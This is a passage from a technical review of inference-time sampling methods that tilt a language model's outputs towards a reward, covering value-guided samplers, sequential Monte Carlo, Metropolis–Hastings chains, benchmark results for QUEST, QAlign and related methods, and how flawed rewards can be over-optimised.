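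Small errors in V̂ can spoil token-by-token sampling. In the letter example, suppose V̂ is correct except that it is 20% too high for every prefix that ends in *a*. The sampler then chooses *a* 54.5% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.35 for strings of 100 letters and about 0.85 for strings of 1,000. The distance grows with length because the sampler repeats the same error at every letter and never revisits a choice.

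Delayed scores do even more damage. In the binary example, each 1 adds β to the reward and has a tilted probability of 0.731. Suppose V̂ gives each prefix the correct value of the prefix one token shorter. Each score is then within a factor of 1.86 of the correct value, but both candidates for the next token get the same score, so the sampler's output has the same distribution as the base model's.

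Rohatgi and colleagues prove that such errors do not multiply if V̂ is the exact value function of some other reward. A consistent V̂ of this kind equals its own average one step later:

V̂(s) = average of V̂(sa), with a drawn from the base model

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* measures departures from this equation by the Bellman error ε, where the two sides differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε at any prefix. The paper proves that sampling over T steps produces a distribution within 2Tε of the target, so when ε is 1%, the bound guarantees nothing for 50 or more steps. Using whole sentences as steps reduces T, but each step needs more draws because a sentence can raise the value by a larger factor than a token can.

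### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo develops many partial responses, called particles, at the same time. Starting from N empty prefixes, it repeats three operations:

1. Extend each particle by one step with the base model.
2. Give each particle the weight V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix).
3. Draw N particles from the list, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

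The sampler copies high-weight prefixes and drops low-weight ones. At the end, it outputs one particle from the final draw. The weights don't include the model's probabilities because the model itself generates the extensions.

In the two-token example, suppose that nine of the ten initial particles start with A and one with B. The B particle has 38.7% of the total weight, so about four of the next ten particles start with B. But there is a 35% chance that none of the initial particles starts with B, and redrawing cannot add it. On average, B's share after the first redraw is 31%, below the correct 39%, even though the values are exact.

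Errors in V̂ have a different effect here than in token-by-token sampling. The weights along a complete response multiply to exp(r/β)/V̂(empty prefix), because each intermediate score appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancels. Any positive intermediate scores would therefore give the right distribution with infinitely many particles, but with finitely many, bad scores can eliminate prefixes that would have led to high-reward responses.

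Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the damage. Let H be the number of steps and c the largest factor by which one step can raise the true value. For each prefix length, compare the correct distribution of prefixes with the one that V̂ implies, and average the ratio of the first to the second over correct prefixes. Let D be the largest of these averages, which is 1 if V̂ is exact. The total variation distance from π is then at most

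H · √( c · D / N )

The measure D is less strict than one based on the worst prefix, since it depends on average error. Even so, with 40 steps, c = 2 and exact values, the bound requires 320,000 particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1. The number actually needed may be much lower, but Golowich and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to √H even when the values are exact.

Their remedy replaces the weighted draw with rejection. The sampler picks a random prefix from the current set, extends it, and accepts the extended prefix with probability V̂(new)/(η · V̂(old)), repeating until it has accepted N of them. The constant η must be at least the largest factor by which V̂ can grow in one step. If the values are exact, one particle is enough, because the method then reduces to token-by-token rejection sampling. If D exceeds 1 by at most ε², the distance from π is at most εH/√N.

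Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of particles needed by any particle method that never uses later scores to choose which earlier prefixes to keep. Even if V̂ is always within a constant factor of the truth, such a method needs more than log H/(4 · log log H) particles in the worst case. The bound is mainly of theoretical interest, since it is still below one at H = 1,000 steps.

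Tests of the theory used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, under two prompts. One prompt defined the base distribution and the other the target, so the exact values could be calculated from the model's log-probabilities. In one experiment, the values were distorted in 50 ways, with 32 particles run for 64 tokens each time. Larger errors in the values went with larger sampling errors, as the theorem predicts.

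The theory did not carry over to mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model guided a smaller language model, and sequential Monte Carlo returned the final particle with the highest score. With 32 particles, it was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems. Both methods generated the same number of responses, but sequential Monte Carlo also called the scorer at every step. When Golowich and colleagues made the scores more or less extreme on ten of these problems, settings with a larger value error often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that extreme scores remove incorrect partial solutions more effectively but also remove some correct ones. This would help find a single correct answer even though it makes sampling from π less accurate.

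### A walk that can go back

Sequential Monte Carlo never deletes a token, so it cannot repair an opening that all its particles share. VGB, the main algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues, moves both forwards and backwards. It treats the possible prefixes as a tree. The empty prefix is the root, adding a token leads to a child, and complete responses are the leaves. From the current prefix s, each step works as follows:

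1. With probability 1/2, stay at s.
2. Otherwise, give the parent of s the weight V̂(s), and give each child sa the weight p(a|x,s) · V̂(sa).
3. Move to the parent or to a child, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

The root has no parent and a leaf has no children. If the values are exact, the children's weights add up to V(s), so half of all moves from an intermediate prefix return to its parent.

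The delayed scores from the binary example show why this helps. They affect whether the walk keeps the last token, even though they cannot guide the choice of the next one. When the walk moves, it deletes the last token 65% of the time if that token is a 0 and 41% of the time if it is a 1.

The walk is correct because it satisfies detailed balance. If we multiply the weights at each prefix s by p(s|x), the base model's probability of that prefix, then the move from s to sa and the move back both have weight p(sa|x) · V̂(sa). In the long run, the walk therefore visits each prefix in proportion to p(s|x) times the total weight of the moves available there. A leaf y has one move, back to its parent, so the walk visits it in proportion to p(y|x) · exp(r/β), as long as the final score is the exact reward. Poor intermediate scores therefore slow the walk down but don't stop complete responses from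 following π.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove how much they slow it. Suppose the final score is exact and every other score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. After a number of steps proportional to

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

up to logarithmic factors, the walk is at a leaf with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and in that case its response is within δ of π. Restarting until a run ends at a leaf brings the total to about H³ steps, and a modified walk needs about H². The error ε does not have to shrink as responses get longer, so a 20% error that ruins token-by-token sampling is harmless here.

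A learned scorer may be accurate on average but badly wrong on a few prefixes. For this case, Rohatgi and colleagues assume only that V̂/V and V/V̂ both average at most 1 + ε over prefixes from π. They no longer need the exact final reward, but the number of steps rises to about H⁵ · (1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴. The guarantee is also weaker. Apart from a set of responses with total probability δ under π, the walk generates each response at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times as often as π does. This is enough to find good responses by running the walk repeatedly and keeping the best, but it does not ensure that the output is a sample from π.

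In the experiments, the walk stopped at the first leaf it reached, which saves time but can bias the output. With trained value functions in the letter example, VGB came closer to the target than token-by-token sampling, and the gap grew with length. In another test, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. The lengths of VGB's test cases matched the target better (an error of 69.75 against 92.2), while the variety and the types of data they contained were about the same.

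One experiment used no training. The model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter e. Any prefix containing an e scored zero. Any other prefix scored αᵏ, where k is the number of tokens left and α is a constant between 0 and 1, a guess at the chance of avoiding an e at each token. For a wide range of α, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those of a sampler that only blocks each e as it comes up. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of these benefits require extra computation.

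The version of VGB for small vocabularies looks up the probability of every next token. A second version draws its moves by rejection sampling and needs only text, but the user must know roughly how large the value errors are and how much one step can raise the value. A Metropolis–Hastings walk would need neither the token probabilities nor these estimates. With equal probability, it proposes to delete the last step or to add one from the base model, and it accepts the proposal with probability min{1, V̂(new)/V̂(old)}. The model's probabilities cancel as in suffix resampling, and the leaves again follow π, though the theorems about VGB's speed do not cover this variant.

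### How accurate must the scorer be?

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models* examines when a scorer lets a sampler avoid an exponential number of operations. It assumes that one step changes V̂ by a factor of at most L, up or down. Without further assumptions about V̂, every sampler that uses only continuations and scores needs at least on the order of L^(2T/3) operations in the worst case. With a Bellman error of at most ε, the lower bound falls to (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For T = 100, the first expression is about 10²⁰ when L = 2, and the second is about 2 when ε is 1%.

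The paper also shows that existing methods can exploit the difference. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, sequential Monte Carlo gets within δ of the target in time proportional to L⁶T²/δ. Accurate scores therefore reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial, but the constants are large. For 20 steps with L = 2, ε = 5% and δ = 0.1, the guarantee requires about 1.7 million particles.

This condition looks much stricter than VGB's, which allows a fixed error at any length, but the two papers measure error differently. Bellman error is measured at each step, and these errors can accumulate. An error of 1% at each of 100 steps can make V̂ wrong by a factor of 2.7 overall. Keeping ε proportional to 1/T keeps the overall factor bounded, as VGB requires. However, the overall error can also stay bounded when ε does not shrink with T. In the letter example, V̂ has a Bellman error of 10%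 at every step, but its overall error never exceeds 20%.

### A Metropolis–Hastings correction

The same paper proposes a chain that removes the bias of stepwise sampling. Each proposal is a complete new response, which the sampler builds with the scorer's help:

1. Draw M candidates for the next sentence from the base model, and score each resulting prefix with V̂.
2. Pick one candidate with probability proportional to its score.
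3. Multiply a running weight w, which starts at 1, by the chosen score divided by the average score of the M candidates.
4. Repeat until the response is complete.

The running weight records how strongly the scorer favoured the sentences it selected. The sampler stores w with the current response and accepts the new one with probability

α = min{ 1, exp((r(new) − r(old))/β) · w(old)/w(new) }

This is exact, even though a finite pool only approximates the ideal stepwise rule. The proof treats the rejected candidates as part of the chain's state. The proposal samples each pool of M sentences from the base model, then picks one with probability (its score)/(M · average score). The target contains the same pools, with the chosen sentence equally likely to be in any of the M positions. The base model's probabilities cancel in the ratio of target to proposal, which leaves exp(r/β)/w.

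In the two-token example with exact values and pools of two, B is in the first pool only 19% of the time, and the sampler chooses B as the first letter in 16% of proposals instead of 39%. Suppose the sampler proposes Bb after drawing a first pool of one A and one B and a second pool of one a and one b. The weight is (10.543/6.201) · (20.086/10.543) = 3.24, so exp(r/β)/w is 6.20. For an Ab drawn from a pool of two As and then a pool of one a and one b, exp(r/β)/w is 1.86. The chain always accepts a proposed move from this Ab to this Bb but accepts the reverse move only 30% of the time, so it stays at Bb longer, which makes up for how rarely B enters a pool.

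Larger pools raise the acceptance rate. The paper shows that if ε is of order 1/T, about T² candidates per step are enough to keep the rate bounded away from zero, apart from rare failures. The total time is then proportional to L · T³, up to logarithmic factors. For 20 sentences, this means about 400 candidates per sentence, or 8,000 generated sentences per proposal, ignoring constant factors. The advantage over sequential Monte Carlo appears at high accuracy, because the number of chain steps grows only with log(1/δ), while the number of particles grows with 1/δ.

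### Values from sampled completions

A user who has a reward only for complete responses can estimate V from its definition by completing a prefix several times and averaging exp(r/β). The sampler in *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to generate a response in I blocks. For each block, it draws M candidates from the base model, completes each candidate K times, averages exp(r/β) over the K completions, and picks a candidate with probability proportional to its average.

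The sampler throws away most of the completions, so each output takes many tokens to produce. With four blocks of equal length, eight candidates per block and three completions per candidate, one output takes about as many tokens as 44 ordinary responses. With eight blocks, it takes about as many as 92. Small K also makes the estimates noisy. In the two-token example, all three completions of B end in "a" with probability 1/8, and the estimated value is then 1 instead of 10.5. If good completions are rare, most estimates miss them, which is also the weakness of importance weighting.

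If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the distance from π is of order I/√M + I · ε, up to logarithmic factors. The bound grows with the number of blocks, although more blocks improved accuracy in the experiments. Li and colleagues note that their proof assumes the same error at every step, but that the error may vary in practice. They recommend K = 3 and four or eight blocks.

The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. Time is relative to ordinary sampling.

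| Method | MATH500 (%) | GPQA (%) | HumanEval (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.0 | 34.3 | 58.5 | 1 |
| Best-of-n | 65.2 | 38.9 | 67.1 | 5.2 |
| Power sampling | 70.8 | 28.8 | 71.9 | 41.8 |
| ETS | 72.4 | 38.4 | 71.3 | 7.4 |

ETS runs its completions in parallel, so the reported times make it look cheaper than it would be for a user who pays by the token. The accuracies are each method's best within a time limit. A completion's reward was 1 if its answer agreed with the majority of the sampled completions and 0 otherwise. The experiment therefore supports using completions to guide generation, but provides little evidence about tilting towards a separate reward model.

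ETS remains biased for any finite M and K. The Metropolis–Hastings correction from the previous section could remove this bias. Its derivation still works when the scores are random, provided that the sampler draws new scores for each candidate, keeps the resulting w, and uses the exact reward of the finished response. A user could then sample exactly from π with noisy value estimates and no trained scorer, but each proposal would require many completions.

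### Which methods also need log-probabilities?

Some published variants need token probabilities, so they do not work through a text-generation interface. A faster version of ETS uses a small model to write the completions and corrects for the substitution with the ratio of the two models' probabilities. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential Monte Carlo to the power distribution, with weights computed from token probabilities.

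| Method | Log-probabilities? | What else the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token rejection sampling | No | Scorer, and a bound on its growth per step |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | No | Scorer |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with rejection | No | Scorer, and a bound on its growth per step |
| VGB, small vocabulary | Yes | Scorer |
| VGB with rejection sampling | No | Scorer, and rough bounds on its error and on growth per step |
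| Stepwise sampling with Metropolis–Hastings correction | No | Scorer |
| ETS | No | Reward for complete responses |
| ETS with a small model | Yes, from both models | Reward for complete responses |
| Power-SMC | Yes | Nothing |

All methods that work with text alone need prefix continuation, and they use it far more often than suffix resampling does. Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens and the response 1,000 tokens in 40 sentences. Sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles and one sentence per step generates only 32,000 tokens, but it makes 1,280 requests and sends about 3.2 million tokens of prompt and prefix. Unless the service charges little for cached text, the user pays mostly for input. Longer steps reduce the number of requests, but they also leave fewer chances to stop a bad response early.

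## How has it performed in experiments?

Most of the evidence on suffix resampling with a separate reward comes from two papers that tested small open-weight models. Faria and colleagues used QUEST for translation in 2024, and Faria and Smith used QAlign for mathematics, knowledge questions and instruction following in 2025. Both samplers usually did better than drawing the same number of independent responses. It is less clear whether they did better because they sampled accurately from their targets.

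### Translation with QUEST

Faria and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter models, Tower and ALMA, to translate English to and from German and Russian, using the WMT23 test sets from the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation. For each of the eight combinations of model and direction, they compared chains of 128 steps at seven values of β with 128 independent translations at nine sampling temperatures.

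The reward came from CometKiwi-XL, a network that rates a translation without comparing it to a human one. A second network, XCOMET-XL, scored the output by comparing it with a human translation. The diversity score measured how little the translations of the same text overlapped in wording. In six of the eight combinations, QUEST had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than ordinary sampling. The gain in quality reached 2 points between English and Russian, but ordinary sampling gave better translations from German into English.

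CometKiwi-XL scores were higher for QUEST in every combination, so the chain raised its reward even where XCOMET-XL scores were lower. Both metrics were trained on human assessments of translations and may share some errors. The paper reports no human ratings of the output.

The chain also found translations that independent sampling rarely produces. For ALMA translating from English into Russian, Faria and colleagues drew another 512 independent translations of each text and counted how many of each method's 128 translations were among them. QUEST had none in this pool more often than independent sampling did.

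A smaller test compared QUEST's samples with a known correct distribution of rewards. GPT-2 wrote summaries of Reddit posts, and the reward depended only on a summary's length, peaking at 7.5 tokens. The rewards of QUEST's summaries followed the correct distribution more closely than those of independently sampled summaries, even when the independent summaries were resampled according to their rewards. This is direct evidence that the chain can approach its target distribution, but length is a much simpler property than quality.

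These results are for QUEST's main target, which requires log-probabilities. Faria and colleagues compared this target with the tilted distribution only for Tower on English and Russian. Quality was about the same, and the tilted distribution produced slightly less diverse translations. The translation results alone therefore provide little evidence about how well the text-only sampler performs.

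### Mathematics with QAlign

In their first set of tests of QAlign, the text-only sampler, Faria and Smith used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model they had trained for mathematics. The reward model started as a copy of the same Llama model and was trained on 64 pairs of Llama's own responses per problem, chosen by whether the answers were correct. They tuned β to get an acceptance rate of about 50% on training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which gave a β of 1.

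They then generated up to 4,096 responses per test problem with each method. On GSM8K, QAlign's error rate kept falling as the chain grew longer. Majority voting soon stopped improving. Best-of-n was ahead of QAlign for a while, but then best-of-n's error rate began to rise. Weighted voting did well at first but fell behind beyond about 9 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per problem, roughly enough to generate 250 responses of 230 tokens.

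The results were less favourable on GSM-Symbolic, which alters the numbers in grade-school maths problems and adds irrelevant clauses. The reward model was less reliable there, and both best-of-n and weighted voting performed worse. Faria and Smith report that QAlign raised accuracy by 98% relative to a single response, but majority voting achieved about the same gain without a reward model, and QAlign needed a large budget to match it.

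### A broader test

The abstract NeurIPS lists for Faria and Smith mentions only their second set of tests, which used a general reward model. The base model was Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on examples to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. Its developers also released a reward model and a version trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model's weights to make preferred responses more likely. This let Faria and Smith compare sampling with DPO training on closely related preference data.

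They again tuned β on GSM8K, this time to 0.5, and used that value for all five benchmarks. MATH500 and GSM8K test mathematics, TruthfulQA contains misleading questions, MMLU-Redux tests general and academic knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a response follows complex instructions. The table shows the percentage scores with 1,024 responses per prompt.

| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority voting | Weighted voting | QAlign | Majority voting, DPO model |
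|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

On IFEval, responses have no short answers to count, so all the voting methods use minimum Bayes risk selection with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap.

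QAlign has the highest score on every benchmark among the methods that use the SFT model. A large part of its gain comes from voting over many responses. Faria and Smith report that QAlign increases average accuracy by 57% relative to a single response, which implies a single-response average of about 43%. Unweighted voting, which does not use the reward, raises that average to 62.3%, and this increase is about four-fifths of QAlign's gain.

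QAlign roughly matches the DPO model on four benchmarks and clearly beats it on TruthfulQA, where it leads by 6.1 points. The DPO model is ahead by 0.1 points on GSM8K, 0.2 on MMLU-Redux and 0.8 on IFEval. QAlign's higher average depends on TruthfulQA and on MATH500, where it leads by 2.2 points. Without TruthfulQA, the averages are 70.9% for QAlign and 70.7% for the DPO model. The table gives no error estimates, but with 500 problems the standard error of a single MATH500 score is about 2.2 points, as large as QAlign's lead there.

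### Why is weighted voting so far behind?

Weighted voting and QAlign should eventually give the same answers, because both estimate averages under the tilted distribution and choose a response by the same rule. On IFEval, however, weighted voting scored 49.5% and QAlign scored 75.4%. If they used the same β, at least one of them had not converged after 1,024 responses. IFEval accounts for two-thirds of the gap between their average scores. Without it, weighted voting averages 61.6%, which is above unweighted voting's 59.7% and 3.3 points below QAlign's average.

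Weighted voting has a known weakness that could explain this, which is that its list of independent responses may contain very few with rewards typical of the tilted distribution. Faria and Smith found that the rewards of a prompt's responses usually formed two bell-shaped clusters. For a single bell curve with standard deviation σ, they show that the tilt raises the average reward by σ²/β. If σ is 3β, the tilted average is three standard deviations above the base model's. Only about one independent response in 740 scores that high, so a list of 1,024 would contain one or two. A chain can reach such responses gradually by keeping good openings. The value of β came from GSM8K, and rewards on IFEval may well be more spread out relative to it.

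But a few dominant weights do not fully explain the IFEval score. If one response had all the weight, weighted voting would return that response, as best-of-n does. Yet weighted voting scored below both best-of-n (59.3%) and unweighted voting (72.6%). Weights somewhere between equal and all on one response may select worse responses than either extreme, or the cause may be a detail of the implementation. Faria and Smith do not explain the score.

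The chain may not have converged either. It starts from an ordinary response and can keep the same opening for hundreds of steps, so its states may stay closer to the base model than samples from the tilted distribution would. Staying close helps if the reward is unreliable. QAlign scored only 2.8 points above unweighted voting on IFEval and level with it on GSM-Symbolic. Faria and Smith take the GSM-Symbolic result as a sign that QAlign is robust to flaws in the reward model, but slow mixing could produce the same result. So could leaving rejected steps out of the stored list, which would weaken the tilt.

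In earlier work on power sampling, Talwar and colleagues used a simple search that periodically copies the most likely unfinished responses. The search recovered most of the accuracy gains of samplers that had not converged, which shows that a sampler can improve accuracy without following its target distribution. When they trained a model to match the power distribution more closely, the gains were inconsistent across models and tasks, so a closer match does not guarantee higher accuracy.

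A few checks that take little compute could narrow down the explanation for QAlign's results. If both methods have converged, the average reward over the chain's later states should equal the weighted average reward over the independent responses. The effective sample size of the weights would show whether a few responses dominated the vote. One could also run a whole-response chain on the independent responses already drawn. This chain has the same target as QAlign but never reuses an opening, so it would help separate the effect of suffix resampling from the effect of using a chain. β was chosen to suit the chain's acceptance rate, and weighted voting might do better with a larger value.

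### Tokens, time and training

All methods in the table used the same number of responses, but QAlign generated roughly half as many tokens as the others because an average step regenerates only half of the response. Faria and Smith add that both the base model and the reward model can reuse computation for the prompt and the kept prefix. They conclude that QAlign needs about half the arithmetic for the same number of responses.

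Independent sampling can answer a single prompt much faster than a chain because the responses can be generated in parallel. Suppose responses have 300 tokens and the model generates 100 tokens per second for each request. With enough hardware, 1,024 independent responses can all be ready after 3 seconds. A chain of 1,024 steps has to generate about 154,000 tokens one after another, which takes about 26 minutes without counting the reward model. Running several chains in parallel reduces the time, but each chain needs its own burn-in.

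Running many prompts at once keeps the hardware busy, but it removes only part of the time difference between QUEST and ordinary sampling. On one graphics processor, Faria and colleagues needed about 6 hours to run QUEST for 128 steps on each of 2,000 source texts and 1 hour to draw 128 ordinary samples per text, although QUEST generated only half as many tokens. Part of the extra time went into scoring every candidate with a large quality metric. Best-of-n and weighted voting also have to score their responses, so QUEST's disadvantage against them would be smaller.

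More recently, *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) reported that power-sampling chains with 160 proposals on Qwen2.5-Math-7B took an average of 330.5 seconds per MATH500 problem. That is too slow for most conversations, but it may be acceptable for a difficult problem or for work that can run overnight.

Faria and Smith's comparison of computation leaves out the training of the DPO model, which took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter for each token, a QAlign run with 1,024 responses of 300 tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, half of them for the reward model. The training therefore took as much computation as about 3,600 such runs. The DPO model also has a lower error rate than QAlign except at large computing budgets. QAlign makes more sense for a few important prompts, or for a reward that changes too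 often to justify training, than for a service with heavy traffic.

### Replications and newer models

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the QAlign results. The base models used with QAlign date from 2024, and many stronger ones have appeared since. QAlign with 1,024 responses solved 58.0% of MATH500, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B after reinforcement learning solves 78.5% with a single response. A stronger model may leave less for a reward to correct, or it may produce better openings for a chain to build on. The existing tests cannot show which effect is larger.

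*Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar chain, based on suffix resampling, to models that answer questions about images. Its target combines a power distribution with three other factors. The first gives less weight to words that would be more probable without the image, the second favours responses in which the model is confident, and the third discourages repetition and very short answers.

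Sampling from the full target raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on five benchmarks from 52.0% to 54.6%. Power sampling alone reached 53.4%, so more than half of the gain came from the power distribution. The confidence factor alone lowered the average from 52.0% to 51.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this factor on its own favours confident mistakes. The full target also helped two other models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which rose from 65.3% to 73.2% on MMStar, a general test of image understanding.

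These gains took 22 to 24 times as many tokens as greedy decoding, counting each token twice because the model processes it with and without the image. A version that resamples only the two most recent reasoning steps used 15 to 18 times as many and averaged 54.3%. The comparison does not include majority voting or best-of-n at the same budget, so some of the improvement may come from generating more text. The sampler also needs token probabilities throughout, so the experiment is evidence for suffix resampling in general but not for the text-only method.

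### Closed commercial models

There seems to be no published test of suffix resampling on a closed commercial model. The closest experiment, in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026), used sequential Monte Carlo to sample from the same kind of tilted distribution with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1. It did not use the models' token probabilities or built-in reasoning.

The models acted as agents in simulated environments, alternating between choosing an action and reading its result, so each response was a whole sequence of actions and results. The sampler ran 15 sequences in parallel and, at selected steps, copied promising ones and dropped others. It did this only between actions, so the service never had to continue a partly written message. A separate open model with 8 or 11 billion parameters, trained on earlier attempts at similar tasks, estimated the future reward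 of each unfinished sequence.

The agent shops online in WebShop, carries out science experiments in SciWorld, and makes objects from simpler ones in TextCraft. The table gives the average score of the best sequence, where 1 is perfect.

| Environment and model | One attempt | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
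| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

The method beat best-of-15 in five of the six cases. Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from having 15 attempts, as with voting in the QAlign tests. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 did worse in TextCraft because it already solved most tasks in a few confident steps. Its attempts then gave the scoring model little variety to learn from, and the sampler dropped some sequences that would have succeeded.

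The method performed less well without a trained scorer. When Hwang and colleagues instead prompted an untrained model to rate unfinished sequences, the two closed models beat best-of-15 in four cases and did worse in two. Training the scorer takes many attempts at similar tasks, which are expensive to collect from a commercial service, so they also tried using attempts by a small open model, which were cheaper. With GPT-4.1-mini, a scorer trained on those attempts still beat best-of-15 in all three environments, though by a smaller margin.

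The experiment shows that a sampler can steer a closed model through text alone. Both methods in the table used the environment's own reward to choose the final sequence, and that reward is also the measure of success, so the experiment does not test what happens when the reward is wrong. It also measures only the best of 15 sequences, so it cannot show how closely the full set follows the tilted distribution.

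## Does it avoid over-optimising a flawed reward?

Reward models make mistakes, and a sampler that favours high scores also favours responses that the reward model has overrated. Over-optimisation occurs when a higher measured reward comes with lower true quality. Faria and Smith present their chain as a way to avoid this, arguing that more computation brings the chain closer to a fixed target, whereas a larger n moves best-of-n to ever more extreme rewards.

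For a given β, the tilted distribution has a fixed average reward and a fixed KL divergence from the base model, so running the chain for more steps cannot push either past its fixed value in the long run. Best-of-n has no such limit, because its output converges on the top-scoring response as n grows, and that response's reward is likely to be a large overestimate. Weighted voting shares the chain's advantage because it has the same fixed target. Whether that target is any good depends on β and on the kind of errors in the reward.

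### Which β matches best-of-n?

If the rewards of the base model's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the tilt raises their average by σ²/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

The highest of n draws usually lies near the score that the base model exceeds once in n draws. At a standard deviations above the mean, the tail of a normal distribution shrinks roughly as exp(−a²/2), and setting this equal to 1/n gives a = √(2 log n). Faria and Smith use a more accurate value from extreme value theory:

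a(n) = √(2 log n) − ( log log n + log 4π ) / ( 2 · √(2 log n) )

The typical rewards of the two methods agree when σ²/β = σ · a(n), so the matching constant is

β = σ / a(n)

With σ = 1, this is about 0.62 at n = 16 and 0.32 at n = 1,024. Multiplying the number of draws by 64 therefore has about the same effect as halving β. Halving β again, to 0.16, would correspond to more than four billion draws. A user can halve β by editing one number, so it is far easier to over-optimise by lowering β than by raising n.

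Best-of-n and the tilted distribution match only in their typical reward. As n grows, the rewards of best-of-n's outputs vary less. At n = 1,024 their standard deviation is about 0.35, while the tilted distribution's stays at 1. The tilted distribution therefore produces more low-scoring responses and more very high-scoring ones. About 16% of its responses score above 4.1, compared with 2% for best-of-1,024. If the reward model is least reliable at the top of its range, the tilted distribution is more exposed to the model's errors than the matching best-of-n.

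### What a stronger tilt does to true quality

Write the measured reward as r = q + e, where q is true quality and e is the reward model's error. Suppose the two are independent and normal, with variances σq² and σe² that add up to σ². The factor exp(r/β) is then exp(q/β) · exp(e/β), so it tilts quality and error separately:

- measured reward rises by σ²/β
- true quality rises by σq²/β
- the KL divergence from the base model is σ²/(2β²)

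If half the variance in the measured reward is error, half of the measured gain is real at every β, so a stronger tilt never makes the responses worse. With σ = 1 and β = 0.32, the measured reward rises by 3.1 and quality by 1.6, at a KL divergence of 4.9.

For other kinds of error, the derivative of average quality with respect to 1/β is the covariance between q and r under the tilted distribution. Strengthening the tilt therefore helps as long as higher-scoring responses tend to be better among those the sampler currently produces, regardless of how score and quality are related among the untilted model's responses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* derives the corresponding condition for soft best-of-n, with each response's percentile in place of its reward.

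Suppose, for example, that base-model rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that responses with reward r have an average quality of r − 0.2r². Compared with the base model, the tilt then changes average quality by

1/β − 0.2/β²

The gain peaks at 1.25 when β is 0.4. At β = 0.2 it falls back to zero, although the average measured reward has risen from 2.5 to 5. A chain that converges perfectly at β = 0.1 produces much worse text than the base model.

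The same paper argues that, for a class of methods that includes best-of-n and exponential tilts, true quality must either move in one direction throughout or have a single turning point. It states this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. For example, if rewards are normally distributed and only responses that score near 3 or near 10 are good, average quality peaks twice as β falls. The conclusion does hold when quality first rises and then falls as the reward increases.

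Its experiments used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as a stand-in for true quality. The measured reward came from much smaller reward models trained on AlpacaRM's preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the preference labels deliberately corrupted. In some runs, best-of-n's true score rose and then fell as n grew, while soft best-of-n with a well-chosen tilt stayed at the peak. When the measured reward always conflicted with true quality, applying no tilt worked best.

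In a more artificial test, the measured reward was wrong only for the top 5% of responses, and a tuned tilt beat best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50. But the tuning used true scores, and best-of-n also avoids the collapse when n is tuned the same way.

### Heavy tails and dependent errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed rewards, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, a sampler that moves 1% of its probability to responses scoring above 1,000 raises the average reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Moving 0.001% to responses scoring above a million gives the same increase at a divergence of 0.0003. With normal rewards of standard deviation 1, an increase of 15 would require a divergence of more than 100.

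If the high scores come from errors in the reward, true quality hardly changes, because almost all responses are the same as before. A high average reward therefore may not reflect better responses, even when the KL divergence is small.

The tilted distribution does not exist for an unbounded heavy-tailed reward, because Z is infinite at every β. A limit on response length makes Z finite, but a single response can still dominate. Suppose the base model produces a particular nonsense response once in a million samples, and the reward model scores it 20β above all other responses, which tie. That response then has 99.8% of the tilted probability. A chain of 1,000 steps would almost certainly miss it, and would show no sign of a problem while sampling from a distribution quite different from its target.

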